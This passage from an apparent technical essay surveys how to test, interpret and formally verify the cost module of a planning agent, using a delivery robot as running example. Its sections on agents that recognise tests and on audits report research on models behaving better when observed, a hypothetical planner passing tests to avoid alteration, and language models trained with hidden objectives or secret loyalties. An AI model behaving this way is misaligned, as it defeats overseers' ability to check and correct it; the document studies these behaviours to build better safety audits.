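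Testers can feed these values of h straight into the planner, but that leaves perception and forecasting untested. If they stage the street with dummies instead, they measure only the combined effect of the weight and the forecast, so a robot with half the proper weight and forecasts twice as high as they should be would pass.

### Changing the cost

Developers can also change the cost and check whether the behaviour changes as the specification predicts. At the bus stop, the robot should switch from the loop to the direct route when w falls below 20. To test this, developers can rerun the same simulated scene with the same random numbers, lowering w a little each time.

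The robot switches to the loop when w times the predicted risk equals 1, the penalty for the extra 10 metres. A switch at a weight of 20 therefore implies a predicted risk of 5%, which is correct. If the robot still takes the direct route at 100 and switches only when developers raise the weight to 200, it is predicting a risk of 0.5%, so developers can detect the forecasting error without reading the forecast.

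Switching a term off altogether is a cruder test. Since a planner responds at once and a trained policy only after retraining, the timing helps to show which of them is in charge. Several other faults can give the same result, and developers may need a further test to separate them:

| Route at the bus stop | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with w = 100, direct with w = 0 | The guardrail term was keeping the robot away | Lower w gradually and look for a switch at 20 |
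| Loop with both weights, but direct with w = 0 after retraining | The policy acts without the planner | Force the agent to plan |
| Loop with both weights, even when the agent plans | The critic or another cost term also penalises the bus stop | Set the critic's estimate to 0 as well |
| Direct with both weights | The predicted risk is too low, or the search misses the loop | Raise w, or give the planner the loop as a starting plan |

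If switching off the guardrail term changes the robot's route, the term matters in that scene. It may not matter in other scenes, and other things may also influence the robot. Developers have to run this test in a simulator or a closed yard, because a robot with its guardrail switched off should not be near passengers.

### A causal definition of an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

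Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start choosing left. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

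1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each one, identify the mechanism that sets its value: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese.
2. Change one mechanism while holding the rest fixed, and record whether the decision rule changes.
3. Cut the variable's effects on everything further along and repeat the change. The mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means. It still adapts to the place of the cheese, because getting the cheese was the last variable in the chain.
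4. Cut the effects of the mouse's choice. If the decision rule now stops responding, it was responding because of what the choice could achieve.
5. Label the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the utility, the thing that the agent values for itself.

The procedure provably finds the right structure under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must act optimally after every change, and experimenters must be able to impose any relationship between a variable and its causes in a way the agent can learn about. Real systems will satisfy these assumptions only roughly.

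A frozen policy is generally not an agent by this definition, because it does not adapt until someone retrains it. Kenton and colleagues treat the policy and its training process together as the agent. A planner can adapt without retraining its policy, as long as its world model reflects the change.

The third step might also show whether the robot avoids people or only camera images of people. In a simulator, developers could make the camera always show an empty street, let the world model learn this, and leave the robot other sensors to locate the passengers. The robot's effective cost depends on what is actually in the street if it still steers round the passengers, and on the camera image if it no longer does.

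### Measuring how well a cost explains behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number, which measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision, the calculation goes like this:

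1. Choose a utility function U, for example the negative of the robot's specified cost.
2. Build a model for each level of competence that an agent could have. Each model is the most random behaviour that reaches that level, and it gives option d a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d]), where a larger β means a stronger preference for better options.
3. Find the β that best predicts the agent's real choices.
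4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gave to each choice, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

If getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, the best β for a mouse that walks towards the cheese 80% of the time is about 0.69. The average log probability of its choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so its score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

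Suppose half the delivery robot's test streets have passengers at the bus stop and half have none. A correct robot takes the loop when there are passengers and the direct route when there are none. It scores 0.69 for the specified cost and 0 for distance alone. A robot whose guardrail has failed always takes the direct route, and scores about 0.15 for the specified cost and 0.69 for distance alone. If none of the streets had passengers, both robots would score 0.69 on both costs, so the scores would not distinguish them.

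The 0.15 is misleading because the best-fitting β is negative, so the robot's behaviour looks slightly more like an attempt to raise the specified cost than to lower it. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent that reliably does the worst possible thing and one that reliably does the best get the same score on their measure. They suggest making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. Anyone using the measure to verify a cost module needs this correction, because without it an agent that reliably maximises the cost will appear to comply perfectly.

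In the experiments, agents crossed a small grid beside a cliff. The score fell as the agents acted more randomly. It also fell when the goal was larger, even though the agents still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When the method searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the goal and a narrower goal than the real one explained their paths better. A high score for a cost function therefore does not show that the designers installed that function.

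The measure also depends on which variables and situations the testers choose, and MacDermott and colleagues expect it to be hard to compute for large systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that their definition has conceptual and technical problems and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That criticism matters most to people who want to know whether a system has goals at all. For a cost module, testers ask the narrower question of whether one written formula predicts the agent's choices better than specific alternatives, such as the formula without its guardrail.

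### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the robot has a probability p of failing on each trip, independent of the other trips. The chance that it completes n trips without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trips without a failure, developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trips, this upper limit is about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the robot fails on fewer than one trip in a million, they would need about three million trips without a failure.

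The limit holds only for trips like those in the test. If one trip in a thousand passes a crowded bus stop, 3,000 random trips will include about three such stops. Developers can learn more by staging 300 of them. If the staged stops resemble real ones and the robot handles all 300 without failing, its failure rate at crowded bus stops is below about 1%, or at most about one such failure in 100,000 ordinary trips.

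Tests can also easily fail to be independent. Running a deterministic planner 300 times on the same scene amounts to one test. If developers find a failure, repair it and run the same 300 scenes again, a clean result no longer supports the 1% limit, because they have fitted the robot to those scenes. The limit also doesn't apply to questions near a threshold, because they weren't drawn at random. Such questions rule out particular faults, but testing on random trips puts an upper limit on the total failure rate, including failures from causes nobody thought of.

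### Agents that recognise tests

A robot may also behave differently in a test than at work. The evidence that AI systems do this comes mainly from language models. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test unlike the training.

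However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a related result soon afterwards. The model misbehaved more in some tests when researchers suppressed internal signals associated with being in a test.

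Unlike language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, the delivery robot is trained on no text. Its cost covers only risk and distance, so it gains nothing by behaving better in a test. A planner with a critic that looks far ahead could gain something. Suppose its world model predicts that engineers alter robots that fail, and that the alteration would lead to higher costs under its present cost function. The plan with the lowest cost may then be to pass the test and behave differently afterwards. LeCun's design does not exclude this, since its intrinsic cost includes terms that engineers might affect, such as a low battery. So far, this is a theoretical argument about planners, not an experimental result.

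Ordinary learning could produce the same difference without any foresight. If every test uses dummies on a marked track, a policy can learn to avoid dummies on marked tracks, much as the CoinRun agents learned to reach the wall. Developers can look for this by replaying recorded street scenes in a simulator, once unchanged and once with track markings added and dummies in place of people. If the specification treats a dummy as a person, the risk and the distances are the same in both versions, and the robot should take the same route.

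## Can the objective be read from inside the network?

If the robot takes different routes in the two versions of the street, its developers know that the dummies or the markings affect its route, but not how. To find out, they can use interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how they produce its output.

The robot's cost formula needs no such study because anyone can read 100h + 0.1d, but the critic and the policy consist of learned weights. To study the critic, an investigator would look for the features of a scene that raise or lower its estimate and compare them with the features in the specification. To study the policy, the investigator would look for anything that represents a goal, then change it and see whether the robot goes somewhere else.

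### Reading a number and changing it

Tsatsos fitted small classifiers, called probes, to language models. A probe can show that a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for one input, contain some piece of information, but not that the network uses it.

Suppose the robot's critic computes two internal numbers, u for the number of people ahead and v for the width of the pavement in metres, and its estimate is V = 2v. On the streets where it trained, every bus stop had five people and a pavement 4 metres wide, and the other streets were empty, with pavements 2 metres wide. The critic therefore returns 8 at bus stops and 4 elsewhere, as if its estimate depended on the number of people. A probe for that number would be perfectly accurate, because the critic does compute it. But setting u to 0 at a bus stop leaves V at 8, while setting v to 2 lowers V to 4. The critic would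 also return 4 on a street full of people if the pavement were 2 metres wide.

The probe finds a correlation, and the edit tests whether it is causal. Edits can also mislead, because they may put the network into a state that no real scene would produce. Careful investigators therefore copy activations from another real scene, or compare their edit with a random one of the same size.

### What a learned reward function responds to

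Byrnes's Prosociality Score Model would be a learned reward function frozen into the cost module. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tested whether people can find out what such a function computes. They expect this to be easier than understanding a policy, because a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. For example, a passenger in a strange city may know that the car is going to the airport without being able to predict the driver's next turn.

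One network that Michaud and colleagues studied had learned the reward for a small grid game in which an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network received a picture from before each move and one from after it. They measured how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, a method called saliency. The network was sensitive mainly to the second picture, although the real rule uses the first picture to find the block.

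They guessed that the network had instead learned to return 0 if a goal block is visible in the second picture and 1 if none is. The agent hides the block when standing on it, so this rule and the intended one give the same answer in the ordinary game. To test the guess, they made pictures that the game would never produce. With the block removed, the network returned nearly 1. With two blocks, one of them covered by the agent, it returned nearly 0 when the right answer was 1. With many blocks, it returned a large negative number.

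In the Atari game Seaquest, another of their networks responded mainly to the score display, and its predictions became much noisier when they removed the score. A network for Breakout followed the ball instead, because the score in that game changes one step too late to help.

Michaud and colleagues could not predict how an agent would behave from the wrong rule they had found. Agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals, where the network's outputs were very inaccurate. But if the game had contained an object that destroyed all the goal blocks, the rule would have sent the agent straight to it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove some irrelevant detail by rewriting a learned reward as a simpler equivalent one before anybody inspects it. This helps with differences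 that never affect the best behaviour, such as potential shaping, but it doesn't show whether a real difference will matter in a street the robot hasn't visited.

### Questioning a critic

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. After ten billion steps of training, the researchers froze the critic and changed one feature of the scene at a time. Because they edited the inputs rather than the activations, their results show what the critic responds to but not which part of the network is responsible.

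The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 scenes, the critic gave a higher value to a diamond together with a pickaxe than to either alone or to neither. A critic that merely associated diamonds with reward would raise its estimate whenever a diamond appeared. The critic also gave a higher value to a ripe plant than to an unripe one in 99.3% of cases, and in 82% of scenes it gave nearby water the highest value when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

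The critic also relied on a shortcut. It has no memory of which achievements the agent has completed, so it estimates the remaining reward from what the agent is carrying. When the researchers gave the agent its late-game inventory, the estimate fell in both early and late scenes for 89% of 10,000 episodes. The critic even typically gives a scene with stone a lower value when the agent has the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it than when it doesn't. The delivery robot's critic could similarly estimate the remaining cost of a round from the number of parcels on board, which would make it wrong about a robot that set out half empty.

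The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. Crafter gives no penalty for this, whereas starving reduces health. Late in an episode, few rewards remain, and because of discounting, losing a health point lowers the return by more than recovering it later would raise it. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's estimate was negative in 72% of cases. The critic had learned the reward well enough here, and the fault was in the reward itself, so checking only whether the two matched would not have revealed the problem. Adding a penalty of 2 for death stopped the behaviour.

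This kind of test covers only the concepts that experimenters think of, because they have to state the expected order in advance. The diamond and plant scenes also came from moments just before a success, when the right answer is easiest to see. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics trained by the same algorithm often give similar estimates to states whose true values differ sharply, and that the problem worsens as a maze grows. If the robot's critic doesn't react when a child appears in the scene, it may have no representation of children, or it may have one that barely affects its output. The planner will underestimate the risk in either case, but the repair may differ.

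### The cheese in the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside the network controlling one of Langosco and colleagues' simulated mice. During training, the cheese had always been in the top right part of the maze. They first examined the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top right corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network therefore seems to pursue both goals, depending on the situation.

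About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% would be close to 0 if the channels affected behaviour only through the position of the cheese.

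Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. The researchers measured the average per-step probability that the mouse would go directly to the chosen square. In small mazes it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

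They also subtracted from the activations the difference that the presence of cheese makes. This made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the same difference did not make it more likely to. For the top right corner, adding the corresponding difference attracted the mouse, but subtracting it did not repel the mouse. If the network stored each goal as a single quantity, we would expect both adding and subtracting to change the mouse's behavior.

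An investigator who deleted the 11 channels could not assume that the cheese goal was gone. The cheese goal is also the one the designers wanted, whereas a safety investigator would most need to find the corner goal. The researchers could push the mouse towards the corner, but they did not identify a matching set of channels for that goal.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or world model.

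The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The probe had just 160 parameters and used only the activations at that square. It did far better than a similar probe given the board itself, so the network must already have computed much of the answer. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions improved when they made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

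To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could move a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers then added to its activations the patterns that the probes associated with the long route. The agent then solved 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the box levels by the long route, depending on which layer they edited. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

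In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found that a network of the same design held plans that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then read that network's plans without a probe. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found 59 that hold paths. In one such channel, a high activation on a square means that a box there will move right. When they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing that of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

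Taufeeque and colleagues also controlled the agent better by editing the path channels than by making edits based on probes. Path-channel edits had a success rate of 86% for box movement and 53% for the agent's own movement, compared with 82.5% and 21% for probe-based edits. They explain that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore be useful for control and still misidentify which channels hold the plan.

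The weights between the channels showed how the network builds a plan. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time. When a path runs into a wall, negative values travel back along it and erase it. After the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

During training, the agent received a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the activations that rank the paths don't contain this penalty. The agent tends to take short paths because a short path usually connects a box to its target before a longer one does. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Suppose the delivery robot's policy worked the same way. Someone who watched it choose short routes might conclude that it had learned the term 0.1d, and someone who searched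 its activations for that term might conclude that it ignored distance. Both would be wrong, and neither could have predicted when the robot would take a longer route.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches for the best option. The evidence is much stronger than for the CoinRun agents, because the researchers found the search itself and not just behaviour that resembles it. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. However, they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. A board game also suits this method unusually well, because each square has its own place in the network. Nobody knows whether a robot's policy, trained on camera images, would store its plans so neatly.

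Developers could instead train a policy that people can read from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple tests. Its case study uses a small room with lava, where the goal was always in the top right corner during training. The tree form helps people detect when a policy has learned the wrong goal, and a revised policy handled moved goals and lava and was still readable. However, this room has far fewer features to test than a street does.

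### Reading a JEPA's latent state

An agent like LeCun's would perceive the street through a JEPA, which has no component to turn its latent representations back into pictures. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) attributes the difficulty of interpreting these models to this design. Investigators mostly have to rely on probes, and a probe for risk works only if the representation contains something that corresponds to risk.

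*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that one kind of JEPA recovers the variables behind its observations in a simple form, but the proof assumes that those variables are independent and follow bell-shaped distributions. According to *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), accurate prediction does not in general guarantee that a model has recovered the causes of what it observes. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) note in *world2vec* that world models can control a system well without representing its dynamics faithfully. Good driving is therefore weak evidence that the robot's latent state contains a readable measure of risk.

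*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out that a model's forecast can ignore a physical quantity that a probe extracts, or use one that no linear probe can find. It proposes measuring how strongly the forecast changes with the quantity and comparing this with how strongly the real outcome changes. The resulting error is 0 if the two match and 1 if the forecast does not respond at all. For the delivery robot, developers could vary the slipperiness of the pavement in a simulator and check whether the predicted stopping distance grows as much as the real one.

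The cost can ignore information in the same way. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) found in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that the latent state may contain accurate task information that barely affects the distance to the goal. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) explains that planners of this type rank plans by that distance alone. Suppose one plan leaves the parcel on the right step but in the wrong light, which moves one latent number 10 away from its goal value. Another plan leaves the parcel on the wrong step, which moves a different number only 0.1 away. The squared distances are 100 and 0.01, so the planner chooses the plan with the wrong step. A probe could detect the mistake every time by multiplying the second number by 1,000, but the cost function doesn't do this.

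Hu and colleagues' remedy is to train the encoder so that latent distances correspond to distances that matter for the task. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) goes further by making the distance between two states reflect the cost of getting from one to the other. This should make planning easier, but it builds a critic into perception. The distance formula is still short and fixed, but an investigator would have to examine the encoder to learn what the agent is minimising.

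### Audits with a planted objective

The researchers in these studies had a good idea of what to look for. An audit is harder because the investigators don't know the objective in advance. To test whether audits work, organisers can plant an objective in a model and see whether other people discover it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give whatever answers it believed reward models would score highly, including answers that exploited the reward models' errors. Reward models are the networks that rate a language model's answers during training. The training material described many such errors, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers rewarded the model for exploiting some of these errors and found that it also exploited others it had only read about.

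Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their successful methods included searching the data, provoking revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often label. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. Access probably made the difference, though four teams are too few to rule out skill or luck.

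*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this exercise into a benchmark of 56 language models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit it when asked. An AI agent investigates them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Behaviours planted with synthetic documents were easier to find than those planted with demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made behaviours harder to find. Marks and colleagues planted theirs partly with synthetic documents, so their teams may have had one of the easier cases.

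These audits show that people and AI agents can sometimes discover an objective that nobody has told them about. They are weaker evidence about cost modules. The language models ran without a separate cost module, so the auditors had no written formula to compare with the models' choices. The audits' organisers also knew there was something to find and could recognise the right answer. Developers who find nothing wrong with a real robot don't know whether the robot is sound or the audit was too weak.

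Developers could estimate how well an audit detects faults by planting some in their own critics, much as mutation testing plants errors in code. For example, they could train some critics on data in which people in wheelchairs never add to the cost, mix these with sound critics, and ask a team to tell them apart. Including sound critics would let them count false alarms. The team would test the critics on varied street scenes, much as AuditBench uses varied prompts. A team that found every planted fault could still miss one of a different kind, and some faults may escape every inspection.

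### Checking the critic instead of the module

In a footnote to *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes suggests a more ambitious use for interpretability. If developers could read the trained critic well enough, they could compare their intentions directly with what motivates the agent, and the intrinsic cost would not have to be perfect. For example, the Prosociality Score Model might wrongly give high scores to films of happy people, and the critic might learn to predict low costs for making such films. Developers who found this in the critic could correct it there without first perfecting the score model.

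The proposal works best for an agent that ranks its plans with the critic alone. In LeCun's planner, a faulty cost module would affect short plans even if the critic were perfect. When the fast policy acts alone, the developers would have to read the policy too.

They would also need a nearly complete account of the critic, because showing that no unwanted motive is present requires explaining everything that moves the estimate. Confirming that the critic responds to human pain is easier, since an investigator only has to find that response and test it with an edit. Mini and colleagues had not found everything that tracked the cheese in a network of 3.5 million parameters, and a critic for a household robot would presumably be much larger.

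Human concepts may not match the critic's inputs either. In the discussion below his post, Byrnes imagines a person who feels physically well but is distressed. The right cost may depend on which of these facts the agent's latent state represents, and people labeling lists of numbers can't easily tell. One commenter proposes training separate networks to translate latent states into text, so that investigators wouldn't have to study the circuits that produce them. But the translator is also learned, and it might leave out the detail the critic responds to. The same commenter suggests making the upper levels of the world model learn slowly enough for tools and people to keep up, perhaps changing little over five years. This would limit representational drift, but also what the agent could learn.

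Because the planner tends to find the critic's errors, investigators would also have to test the critic on the plans the planner prefers, not only on recorded streets. They would need to hold back some tests too, because if developers retrain the critic until a particular probe gives the right result, the training may change what the probe detects without changing the motive.

Nobody has read a critic this thoroughly. Naderi and colleagues could confirm that theirs distinguished ripe plants from unripe ones, in a game whose scenery consists of 18 textures. A partial reading still helps developers choose what to test. If an edit shows that the delivery robot's critic responds to pavement width, they know to test the robot in a staged crowd on a narrow street.

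## What can be proven, and what must be watched in operation?

A test, such as staging a crowd on a narrow street, checks one scene at a time, while a proof can cover every case in an exactly defined set, including cases nobody would think to test. The difficulty of the proof depends on the claim. Engineers can prove that a few lines of code compute 100h + 0.1d. They can often prove that a modest neural network keeps its output within limits over a stated range of inputs. Nobody can yet prove that a whole delivery robot keeps its true cost low on a real street, because the proof would need a correct mathematical description of the street.

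### Proving the code

To prove something about a program, engineers state what they assume about its inputs and what must then be true of its output. For the robot's cost function, they might assume that h is between 0 and 1 and d is between 0 and 10,000 metres, and require the result to differ from 100h + 0.1d by no more than a tiny rounding error. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, can confirm that the code meets this requirement for every permitted input.

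Writing a proof also means dealing with inputs that ordinary tests tend to leave out. Suppose a sensor fault makes the program divide zero by zero while computing h. On most computers the result is NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is above or below a limit comes out false. A guardrail written as "discard the plan if h is above one in a million" would therefore keep the plan, while "keep the plan only if h is at most one in a million" would discard it. The two rules do the same thing for ordinary numbers, but an attempt to prove that only low-risk plans get through would succeed only for the second.

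Engineers have formally verified programs much larger than a one-line cost function. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann cites seL4, the core of an operating system. Formally verified components like it withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann adds that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with system size. The cost function is easy to verify by comparison, but the proof covers only the function itself. It assumes that d is in metres, so ruling out the centimetre error also requires a proof that the map software supplies metres.

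### Bounding a network with two neurons

When the cost module contains a trained network, such as Byrnes's Prosociality Score Model, there is no formula to compare it with. Engineers can still prove limits on its output. Suppose a tiny network turns x, the number of people near the robot's path, into a crowding score y that should never exceed 1:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b

The neurons a and b are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into 0. The simplest way to bound y is to carry intervals through the network. For x between 0 and 3:

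1. The first neuron receives a value between 0 and 3, so a is between 0 and 3.
2. The second receives a value between −1 and 2, so b is between 0 and 2.
3. The score is therefore at most 3 − 0 = 3 and at least 0 − 2 = −2.

These bounds are correct, but they are too loose to prove the limit of 1. They combine the largest a with the smallest b, although a is 3 only when x is 3, and then b is 2. Splitting the problem into two cases shows that the highest possible score is exactly 1. If x is at most 1, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is above 1, both neurons are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

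A network with n neurons may have 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons, but good tools avoid most of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks of that size for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. It proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. The program never had to split on anything close to all 300 neurons in one line of search.

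### Why exact verification is hard in general

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether some permitted input makes a ReLU network break a limit is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, because one can simply run the network on the offending input. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in that class.

They showed this by turning a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r", and asks whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a condition with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

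y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each condition, the network computes 1 if at least one value is true and 0 otherwise. It then adds up these results, so the total reaches n only if all n conditions hold. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A method that could quickly decide whether the output of any such network can reach n could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

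The result concerns the worst case. The networks engineers care about may be much easier, and engineers can train them to be easier.

### What verifiers can handle now

Developers of verification tools compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams worked on 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven teams and 24 sets. The winning tool that year, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, which two researchers wrote with an AI coding assistant in two months, settled 3,108. The largest network had 138 million parameters.

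That success rate of 94% doesn't carry over to a robot. The problems were selected, and most are about whether small changes to one particular input can alter the network's answer. One set concerns camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a delivery robot's camera moves between two frames. Even the effects of small changes can be hard to rule out. One image classifier labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, but only 66.0% of the pictures were both labelled correctly and proven by α,β-CROWN to keep that label under any change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in the pixel values.

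Developers would want to prove that the robot's risk score is high for every picture of a street with somebody in the way, but nobody has an exact description of that set of pictures. Another set of problems in the competition suggests a partial solution. It connects a network that draws pictures of a car at a chosen distance to a network that estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. The range of inputs can now be described in terms of the car's distance, but the proof covers only pictures that the first network can draw.

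The tools can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. To catch such errors, the organisers included 100 networks made from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers. Rounding is another difficulty, because many tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while real networks compute with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

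Developers need to verify a frozen cost module only once. However, if the module reads a latent state and the encoder keeps learning, the meaning of that state can change. A proof that the score is high whenever the first latent number is above 4 will stay valid even after that number stops representing risk.

### Proving something about the whole agent

To prove that the robot will never hit anyone, engineers need a way to reason about all its future steps at once. They can use a certificate, a function of the state that shows the robot is still in a safe region. Suppose somebody is standing still g metres ahead, the robot's speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by r metres per second every second. A suitable certificate is

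B = v² / (2r) − g

The first term is the stopping distance, which is 1 metre at 2 metres per second with r = 2. The robot can therefore stop in time as long as B is at most 0. If the controller always brakes before B rises above 0, a robot that starts in the safe region stays in it, however long the trip.

For complicated machines, engineers train a neural network to act as the certificate and then verify it. The competition included such problems, but the states had only two to six dimensions and the networks had at most a few thousand parameters. A related set of problems about the stability of a small drone represented the drone with a neural network trained to approximate its physics.

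Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. A system in their sense needs three things:

- **A world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what nobody knows for certain.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. For the robot, it might require the chance of hitting anyone on a trip to be below one in a million.
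- **A verifier** shows that the system meets the specification in that world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

The evidence that a system is safe may be a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence. They note that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, although OpenAI had spent months evaluating it. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of civil engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

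LeCun's agent already has a world model and a written cost, but its planner uses them to choose actions and doesn't prove anything. A verifier that used the robot's own world model would repeat its mistakes, so it would approve a plan that relies on passengers standing still. The verifier needs a separate model in which people may step in any direction.

### A proof is only as good as its model

On an icy pavement, r might be 0.5 instead of 2. The stopping distance at 2 metres per second is then 4 metres, and the robot hits a person standing 2 metres away. The proof was correct, but it applied only to a robot on dry ground. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that for learned models, good predictions are not enough to establish safety. Errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation or execution, and can persist when the model updates.

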